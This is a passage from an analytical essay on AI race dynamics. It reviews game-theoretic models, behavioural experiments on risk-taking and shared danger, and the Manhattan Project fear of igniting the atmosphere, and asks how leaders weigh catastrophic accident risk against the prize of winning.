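Suppose blame for the accident would lower a fully accountable ruler's payoff by 20, on top of the shared damage. At q = 1, the smallest worthwhile prize rises from 8.3 to 21.7 for that ruler, but only to 11.7 for one who would feel a quarter of the blame. So insulation from punishment can still matter in the bottom row, provided that people can still punish someone after the accident and that they dislike accidents more than defeat. An audience that would sack a leader for losing the race gives an accountable leader a reason to take more risk.

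In the formula, the effect of a scientist's warning depends on its content and on q. At q = 1, convincing the ruler that the catastrophe would be ten times worse does not change V*. Convincing the ruler that the chance of success is 0.3 rather than 0.6 raises V* from 8.3 to 16.7, because the prize is less likely. At q = 0, the same revised estimate raises V* from 75 to 250 for a ruler who bears the whole loss, and from 25 to 75 for the insulated ruler.

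Correcting a misperception therefore matters far more when the rival might also stop. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of the worst, would not halt the race because the winner would still take everything. That follows if q stays at 1. But both governments would see the disaster, and q would fall if each then thought the other more likely to stop.

### A rival who seems less careful

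So far both sides have had the same chance of success. In practice a government may think that its own engineers are more careful than the rival's, and several AI developers have given this as their reason for racing. Tan adds the belief to the model by giving each side its own chance of success. With φ and q included, the smallest worthwhile prize becomes

V* = [I + φD·((1 − π_self) − q(1 − π_rival))] / π_self

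Suppose the ruler thinks the home programme has a 0.6 chance of success and the rival's has a 0.5 chance, and the rival is certain to go ahead. V* is then 4.2 for a ruler who bears a quarter of the loss and −8.3 for one who bears all of it. The negative figure means that the ruler would go ahead even if winning brought a moderate loss, just to keep the rival's more dangerous system from coming first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals D(π_self − π_rival), which is 10 here.

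Accountability now has the opposite of its usual effect. The ruler who feels the loss more races harder, because racing looks like the way to reduce the danger. In this example, that happens only when the rival's probability of going ahead, q, is above 0.8. Below that, the insulated ruler is more reckless.

Katzke and Futerman give an example with the same structure. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. Building one therefore carries a 10% risk and holding back a 20% risk, so a state concerned only with its own survival goes ahead, despite the threat to humanity.

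The saviour premium depends on a government's belief that it is more careful than its rival, and that belief may be false. Two governments can both hold it, though at most one can be right, and both will then race harder than if they thought themselves equally careful. In that situation, overconfidence about safety does more damage than indifference to it.

A ruler might also expect the rival to have a better chance of success. Tan assumes that time spent on safety research raises this chance, but compares leading and following at a single moment. If holding back delays the first deployment, the rival's system will have had more safety work. If the rival's chance of success is then 0.7, V* at q = 1 is 25 for a ruler who bears the whole loss and 12.5 for the insulated one. The loss no longer cancels, and insulation again makes a ruler more reckless. The cancellation effect therefore requires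 a rival who will deploy at once with the same risk.

### Models in which danger restrains

In several other models, a large enough shared danger holds competitors back. These results conflict with Tan's less than they seem to, because each model relaxes one of those conditions.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates gets AGI first with probability x, where x is less than one half.

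Suppose coming first is worth A = 100, coming second is worth B = 20, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first by x = 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. The higher chance is worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20, but accelerating also brings on the shared loss, c. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries then end up worse off than if both had been cautious. If c is 30, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival loses more than it gains, so mutual caution is stable.

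This model also contains Tan's result. Once one country has accelerated, both lose c whatever the other does. For the other country, staying cautious is then worth 40 − c and accelerating is worth 60 − c, so it accelerates however large c is. The danger therefore restrains a country only while its rival is still cautious.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries choosing before a race begins, while the AGI race is already under way and a rival will accelerate by default. This is in effect an estimate of q, and it can't be checked with the algebra. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI could arrive. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, but each country has to be able to detect the other's cheating.

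Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a state would rather not race if its rival also held back. They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

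That requirement is very lenient because they assume that racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. Their reason is that even a state that races alone could provoke a pre-emptive attack or lose control of its system. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the same table would describe a prisoner's dilemma.

A moratorium can also be stable under slightly different assumptions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and they treat pausing as fully safe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of winning safely, and allow C to exceed that value. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe could not be worse than the rival's victory at full enmity.

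The formulas give two thresholds for C when two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and capability largely determines who wins. If C is above about 1.6, a state will pause as long as the other pauses. If C is above about 8.9, it will pause even if the other races. Between these thresholds, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. When chance plays a larger part in who wins, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

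I would put little weight on the upper threshold, although it appears to refute Tan because danger restrains a state whose rival is certain to race. In this model, a state that pauses against a racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. Pausing therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and if C is large enough, this small cut outweighs the lower chance of victory. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, pausing would not cut the risk, C would cancel out, and the threshold would disappear. It is hard to see how a government that had really stopped developing superintelligence could win 18% of the time. The lower threshold does not depend so heavily on that assumption.

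In the remaining models, competitors can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. Only further development is dangerous, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of disaster. If its rival has already stopped, the firm stops too, because it is now the only source of danger. A firm that understands this can stop first, confident that the other will follow, and the danger limits how far either will go.

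The rival's response now follows from what the firms can see, instead of being a number the modeller picks. If a firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, each may race because the other is racing, and disaster becomes certain.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any time and restart after a pause. The highest safe level of technology rises steadily as safety research advances, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is above it. Both firms' profits grow faster if they race than if they keep to the safe level. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant above that level, staying at it together is better for both only when that risk exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable. When it is high, restraint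 is stable but racing by both firms is not.

This is close to the opposite of Tan's conclusion, and it depends on firms being able to see and answer each other's moves. A firm that speeds up knows that the other will too, so it would add avoidable risk without getting far ahead. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can conceal their best systems for a while, because one that cheats builds a longer lead before anyone reacts. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that the risks accumulated during a race could create conditions for cooperation.

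### The pull of the prize

A loss that both sides share can cancel out in a formal model, but only the winner gets the prize. Findings about leaders' private benefits should therefore carry over from deliberate war to shared AI accidents better than findings about leaders' insulation from losses.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to measure the two forces separately. In the model, three AI companies go through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the baseline, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each company may use for research, set to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe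 to 6%.

Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger for a company to accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, the monthly rate at which the companies discount the future. (These are percentages of accumulated hazard, which are not quite the same as percentage points of probability.) A racing company requires 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 comes from the same discounting, and 0.50 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, because each company ignores the loss its speed causes the other two. The remaining 7.5 comes from competition for the commercial prize.

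That last number partly depends on how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then made the contest strong enough to account for whatever part of that half the other two forces did not. Removing each force and seeing how far the risk falls is a more informative test.

| Share of the gap in catastrophe risk due to the contest | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
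| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Hazard externality removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the damage acts as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. The prize explains more of the racing than indifference to others' losses does at the higher level of danger, and somewhat less at the lower level. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and treats it as the upper end of a range, so neither column is a forecast.

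In Gan's model, one company can lower the chance of catastrophe by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. The shared loss does not cancel out because every company's development adds to the danger, whereas in Tan's model only the first deployment counts.

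A ruler's private benefits increase V in the earlier formula. Suppose winning is worth 40 to the country and the ruler adds another 40 for personal power, raising V to 80. If the rival would match restraint and the ruler bears the whole loss, the gamble is worth taking only when V exceeds 75, so the personal gain tips the decision. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the threshold is 8.3, so the ruler would gamble even without the personal gain. Private benefits never cancel out of the formula, but they too change the decision mainly when the rival might have waited.

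Personalist rule also weakens the case for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman count the domestic power that a superintelligence would give its controllers among the dangers of a race, because that power would probably destroy liberal democracy in the country that built it. A personalist ruler has no liberal democracy to lose and would hold the power personally, so it would be a benefit to that ruler. If the benefit is large enough, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

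The standard remedy for dangerous competition over a prize is to share the prize. Tan calculates that, with the numbers used above, the loser would have to receive 47% of it for states to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Bova and colleagues add a profit-sharing pledge to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If every firm promises half of its winnings to causes that all the firms value as highly as their own profits, the pledge effectively halves enmity, and the leading firm doubles its safety level unless it was already more than halfway to full safety.

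These schemes share money or access, which may satisfy a company or a finance ministry. But a ruler who wants AI as protection against a coup gains little from a treaty that pays the country 47% of someone else's profits.

### Rulers are missing from the models

None of these models includes an individual leader, whether dictator or president. The players are states in the models by Tan, by Abraham and colleagues, by Katzke and Futerman, and by Roussel and colleagues. They are firms in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as single rational actors and leave out domestic political contests, such as the American election cycle. Abraham and colleagues note that one country might be better than another at pushing the risks onto others,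 but they do not model this. Nobody has estimated φ or the private part of V for any actual ruler, so the figures of 0.25 and 40 used here show only the direction of the effects.

Regime type might still matter a good deal by affecting what rivals believe. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. Faster detection can make matters worse for a while, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

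A government facing a ruler who answers to nobody may well suspect that the ruler will never stop. It would then set q close to 1 and race, no matter how accountable its own leaders are or how large they think the danger is. This can happen even if the ruler is not unusually reckless, as long as other governments believe the ruler is.

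## Experiments on risk-taking in races and under shared danger

Formal models assume that players calculate their best move, which people in a race may not do. Researchers therefore pay volunteers to play simplified races, or games in which a danger threatens the whole group, and observe how they behave. Volunteers playing for a few pounds are in a very different position from heads of government, but an experimenter can change one feature of the game and keep the rest the same, which nobody can do with wars.

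### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. An unsafe move also earned more points than a safe one, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

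A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a winner half of whose moves were unsafe had a 30% chance of losing everything.

With a 90% maximum, two players who always chose unsafe moves could each expect about 7 points in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, compared with 59 if both always played safe. But against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and is worth about 99 points. Each player therefore wants to be slightly less careful than the other, much like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

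Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose unsafe moves about 56% of the time. They also predicted that a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by having each player pick one of six gambles, would be related to unsafe play. They found no such relationship.

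The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing how players behaved. Its members chose unsafe moves 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) People may therefore respond to a large enough change in risk, but the evidence is weak. The difference is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant in the main regressions. The 10% group also had an unusual make-up, since 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

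In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe play. The odds that a player would move unsafely were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. Part of this difference may come from pairs that were reckless throughout. In an analysis that gave each pair its own underlying rate of unsafe play, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. For a player who had just moved safely in a roughly level race, the odds ratio fell from about 1.9 to 1.3.

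The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this result is significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When a player had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead taking more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han do cite support from earlier experiments on contests, in which people took greater risks when they had little chance of winning.

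Under the rules, only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can make unsafe moves at no risk. But a lagging AI programme could cause a disaster without ever catching up.

To explore how unsafe play might spread, they also simulated a population of players using four simple strategies. Two ignored the opponent, and two copied the opponent's last move, one beginning safely and the other unsafely. When players were under strong pressure to adopt the strategy with the highest payoff, the copiers who began unsafely did best at a maximum risk of 60%, and those who began safely did best at 90%. Two copiers who begin the same way keep playing that way. The simulation fitted the real players best when its players followed payoffs only loosely, so it illustrates how unsafe play might spread more than it confirms that explanation.

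Most importantly, a player's setback did not harm the opponent, so the experiment tests how people behave in a race but not how they treat a shared loss. Every player also had a rival, so the results do not show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. Extending the setback to the loser would hardly have changed the incentives, because the loser had fewer than 20 points at stake in a typical race and the winner had over 100. A real test of shared danger would have to give both players something valuable to lose besides the prize.

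### Groups that lose together

Most experiments on shared danger come from research on climate change. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) devised a game that many others have adapted, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated its riskiest version. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they all keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all face the same chance of losing that money.

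Milinski's team set that chance at 90%, 50% or 10%. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Reaching the target is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%, and about half of the groups facing that risk reached it. Only one of the ten groups at 50% did so, and none at 10%. So people respond to the size of a shared danger when their own restraint can remove it. But about half of the groups at 90% still failed, even though success would have left their members far better off than paying nothing.

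In that game everyone knew how much restraint was enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people do not know. In the experiment, 400 students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost money (€15 in the basic version). The students announced their plans before buying, but the plans were not binding.

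In two of the four versions, the students knew that they needed 150 chips. Eighteen of those 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, including all ten that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that the catastrophe was certain. These groups proposed to buy more than the others, about 167 chips on average compared with 150, but then bought only about half as many.

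The difference is that, with a known threshold, a student who fails to buy a fair share can bring the €15 loss on everyone, including themselves. With an unknown threshold, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays, but an expensive chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would gain if everyone bought more, but nobody has a reason to go first.

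A government developing AI has a similar problem. Nobody can tell its leaders how many months of testing separate a safe system from an uncontrollable one, so no single month looks decisive. Uncertainty about the damage did not hurt cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, but even the smallest possible loss there, €10, was more than the €6 cost of a fair share. The experiment therefore does not cover disagreements like the one over AI, where some people think the danger is close to zero. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* comes closer. In that experiment, uncertainty hurt cooperation most when players did not even know how likely each possible threshold was.

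Better science might help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment that used several ranges, each averaging 150 chips. Four of ten groups succeeded when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

These students made one decision each, whereas governments can watch each other over years. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 players in groups of six play ten rounds. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the threshold's possible range. The table shows how much groups contributed relative to the threshold, or to the middle of its range.

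| Experiment | What players knew about the threshold | Average contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | Exactly 150 | 101% |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | Between 100 and 200 | 51% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | Exactly 120 | 99% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | Between 0 and 240 | 85% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | Between 0 and 240, then between 84 and 156 | 91% |
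| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | Between 0 and 240, then between 108 and 132 | 104% |

Uncertainty did less damage in the repeated game, perhaps because players could see and respond to each other's contributions, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The two games also had different payoffs, so the comparison is rough. Only the more precise warning clearly raised contributions, but the fall in the number of catastrophes was not statistically reliable.

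A larger experiment with 750 people, reported by Hurlstone, White and Newell in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, suggests that uncertainty matters most when safety requires a large sacrifice. It found no harm from uncertainty when players had to give up about half of their money to reach the middle of the range, but uncertainty lowered contributions when they had to give up three-quarters. A leader who expects AI to bring enormous power would see restraint as a very large sacrifice, so uncertainty could make that leader less willing to hold back.

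Tan predicts that a smaller disaster would not halt an AI race. Milinski and Stefania Innocenti tested a similar idea by adding partial losses during the game, as the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) reports. Many groups paid more just before each round in which they might lose money, then cut their payments again, and their overall success did not improve. About 40% of participants paid very little and relied on the others to make up the difference. The Max Planck Society calls them a fixed type of person whom nobody can discipline, but ten-round games are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

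People may cooperate about as much whether a danger strikes them separately or all at once. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* that a small chance of a severe loss had no appreciable effect on cooperation in either case. Vesely and Wengström, however, found in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* that risk stopped cooperation from declining over time, again in both cases.

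The shared-danger games show that people can restrain themselves to avoid a common disaster, but none of these games has a prize for coming first. The race experiment shows that people copy a careless rival when they endanger only themselves. An AI race would combine a large prize with a shared loss, and none of these experiments includes both.

### Whether a taste for force is a taste for risk

Whether selecting forceful leaders makes an AI accident more likely depends partly on whether willingness to take risks is one trait or several. If it is several, a ruler who starts a risky border war might be quite cautious about unfamiliar technology.

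Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) compared 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were games with money, some asked how often people did risky things, and others asked people to describe their own attitudes. The measures agreed little with one another. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* gives average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 within each type of measure and 0.03 to 0.13 across types. With a correlation of 0.1, one score accounts for 1% of the variation in another.

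Frey's team nevertheless found a general tendency to take risks underlying the measures, comparable to general intelligence. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, this general factor accounted for 61% of the variation that their statistical model explained. Seven narrower factors, including health, money, traffic and work, accounted for the rest. Scores on the general factor were also stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85.

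Risk-taking therefore seems to be partly one general trait and partly several separate ones. A political system that favours risk-takers in general would bring to power leaders somewhat more willing to risk an accident. But one kind of behaviour, such as starting disputes, is a poor predictor of another. Most of these measures also concern risks to the people taking them, whereas a ruler who cuts AI testing short mainly endangers others. So the selection mechanism probably carries over only weakly to AI accidents.

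The null results in the games are not strong evidence that personality is irrelevant. Fernández Domingos and Han measured attitudes to risk with a single choice among gambles. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, found that behavioural tasks give much less stable results than questions about a person's attitudes and habits. However, Barrett and Dannenberg used a questionnaire and also found that risk aversion had no discernible influence on what students did. In both experiments, the situation seems to have affected behaviour more than personality did.

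### Overconfidence without an enemy

In the classic experiment on overconfidence and war, *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006) by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, volunteers played the leaders of countries in conflict. On average they overrated their chances of success, and the most overconfident were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Volunteers with higher testosterone also had higher expectations of success, but this link did not hold among men or women considered separately, so the hormone may not have been the cause. A later trial, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave men either testosterone or a placebo and detected no effect on risk aversion, willingness to compete or any of six other outcomes.

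A wargame player who expects to win may be overrating their own skill or underrating the opponent. An AI accident involves no opponent, so overconfidence would have to mean trusting one's own engineers too much or reading too much into a reassuring test.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were even more overconfident when forecasting future events.

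Both mistakes are called overconfidence, but the wargame players were too optimistic, while the officials were too certain, and a person can be too certain of bad news. The officials also tended to overrate the probability of whatever statement they were given. When half of them judged a statement and the other half judged its opposite, the two average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. Officials considering whether an AI system is safe might therefore overrate its safety, and officials considering whether a rival is about to win might overrate that too. The wording of a briefing could push a government in either direction.

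The extended version of Tan's model gives an idea of what such errors might cost. Suppose, as before, that deployment costs 5, a catastrophe costs 100 and the ruler bears the whole loss. If the rival would wait, a ruler who thinks the system has a 90% chance of being safe will go ahead for a prize of about 17. If the true chance is 57%, the prize ought to be at least 84. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the two figures are 5.6 and 8.8, so the error hardly matters. (Nobody knows whether officials would misjudge AI as badly as they misjudged these survey questions.)

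People's overconfidence in their own judgement may be partly correctable. A random selection of the officials spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes, and their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a real improvement, but they would have done better still, scoring 0.250, by answering "50%" to every question.

### Harm that nobody intended

A leader who would refuse to order a massacre might still accept a chance of causing one by accident. Experiments on moral judgement suggest that people treat the two differently, but less so than one might think.

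In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Marc Hauser and colleagues (2007) gave website visitors a series of dilemmas. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where one man is standing. In the first version, the man's body stops the trolley. In the second, a heavy object behind him stops it, and his death is a side effect. About 56% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley in the first version, compared with 72% in the second.

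People have much less sympathy for someone who is indifferent to a known side effect. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) asked people about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman does not care about the environment and goes ahead. 82% of those who read this story said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23% said the chairman helped it intentionally. A ruler who ignores a clear warning about AI might therefore get little credit for not having wanted the disaster.

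In both experiments the harm was certain, whereas an AI accident is only a possibility. Fiery Cushman (2008) found in *Crime and Punishment* that people judge whether an act is wrong mainly by what the person believed and wanted, but decide on blame and punishment partly by what happened. If voters or regime insiders think the same way, a leader who gambles recklessly with AI and is lucky will face little punishment.

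These findings also give a reason to take less comfort from a leader's peaceful record. Some leaders avoid war because they are unwilling to kill people deliberately. That unwillingness would do less to stop them from rushing an AI programme, because they would not think of themselves as harming anyone.

### Students, officials and heads of government

Most of the players in these games were students or online volunteers, and political scientists have long doubted that such people can stand in for leaders. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared how elites and ordinary people responded to 162 experimental treatments and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* similarly found that one group of American officials was about as overconfident as 775 members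 of the public who took the same survey online, despite the officials' expertise and professional interest in being right.

Those officials answered quickly and would presumably take more care over a real decision. They would also have advisers, though group discussion does not always remove individual biases and sometimes makes them worse. More importantly, they were students at military colleges in NATO countries or with NATO links. China does not send its officials to these colleges, and the students were people such as colonels, not heads of government.

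The experiments are therefore a better guide to overconfidence than to the behavior of personalist rulers. Nearly everyone shows overconfidence, so there is little reason to expect leaders to be free of it. Copying a careless rival may also be common, although that result comes from one exploratory analysis of people playing for £2. But personalist rulers are unusual, because they fought their way to power and nobody can now remove them. We can infer little about them from evidence that officials resemble the public on average.

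## Historical cases of leaders told of a danger they would share

Historical cases involve real leaders, whom experimenters can't recruit, but too much differs between the cases for a controlled comparison. Three episodes come closest to a shared accident risk: the wartime fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, the Cuban missile crisis, and the forecast that nuclear war would cause a global winter. In each one it matters who knew about the danger, what odds they heard, who decided, and what, if anything, held them back.

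### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on the design of nuclear weapons. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere began with Edward Teller, who raised it at that meeting. The explosion would heat the surrounding air to temperatures never before reached on Earth, and nitrogen nuclei might then collide hard enough to fuse and release more energy. If that energy made the nuclei in the neighbouring air fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

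This danger had much the same structure as a severe AI accident. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a single test could have caused the disaster without any act of war, and that a secret German programme could have caused it as easily as the American one.

Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. That is the opposite of "Better dead than Red", the Cold War attitude that might lead officials to gamble on AI. But Compton did not stop the project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Oppenheimer thought they had to press ahead because German scientists might be building a bomb too, and they would try to quantify the risk in the meantime.

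These two attitudes are hard to reconcile. If an American bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so could a German one, and stopping the American project would have saved nobody unless the Germans also stopped. This is Tan's cancellation effect in wartime. If the danger was real, the most useful response might have been to convince the Germans of it. Compton never had to choose, because further calculations soon persuaded the group, including Teller, that the reaction could not spread.

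The reason is that very hot air loses energy quickly. Its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

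The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6. To come that close, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to about 100 billion degrees, far beyond the power of any weapon then under consideration. The three physicists still recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

### Three in a million

LA-602 does not give a probability. The famous figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. She wrote that Compton would have abandoned the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces Buck's passage. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's odds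 as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

Buck's story is doubtful for the more basic reason that the physicists' calculation contained no element of chance that could produce a figure like three in a million. They were comparing the rate at which hot air gains energy with the rate at which it loses energy, and if the losses are larger, the reaction dies out. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied in a 1991 Scientific American interview that he had been worried at the first test. Compton may have meant a rough personal limit, which Buck then presented as the result of a calculation.

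If someone did apply that limit, it was less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, not counting the people who would never have been born.

The real uncertainty was whether the 1942 calculation was right. Ord compares it with a later mistake by Los Alamos scientists, who expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. They had spent much longer on that problem and knew more about fusion by then. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the 1942 calculation should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was.

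Even a small chance of error can push the risk well above Compton's limit. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the argument was mistaken, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the atmosphere would ignite if the argument was mistaken. The overall risk would be ten in a million, more than three times the limit.

But the physicists had an independent reason for confidence. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe compared the bomb's surroundings with the interior of stars. Nuclear reactions in the air or water around a bomb would be less frequent than in a star, where even the faster reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. An error in one argument would not necessarily affect the other.

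The public heard several versions of the odds. After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", Time reported. According to Inside Science, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible". A senator could easily have taken the first phrase to mean that a small danger remained. A leader who depends on such summaries may overrate a danger that scientists have ruled out, or underrate one that worries them.

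### Who decided to go ahead

There is no good evidence that anybody told Franklin Roosevelt or Harry Truman about the danger. Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told The Real News Network that no scientist had come forward to warn of it. But Robert Serber, a Berkeley physicist, recalled in his notes to *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that the idea got into a document that went to Washington, and that people there kept asking about it. Some officials probably heard of it, then, but Serber did not say that it reached a president.

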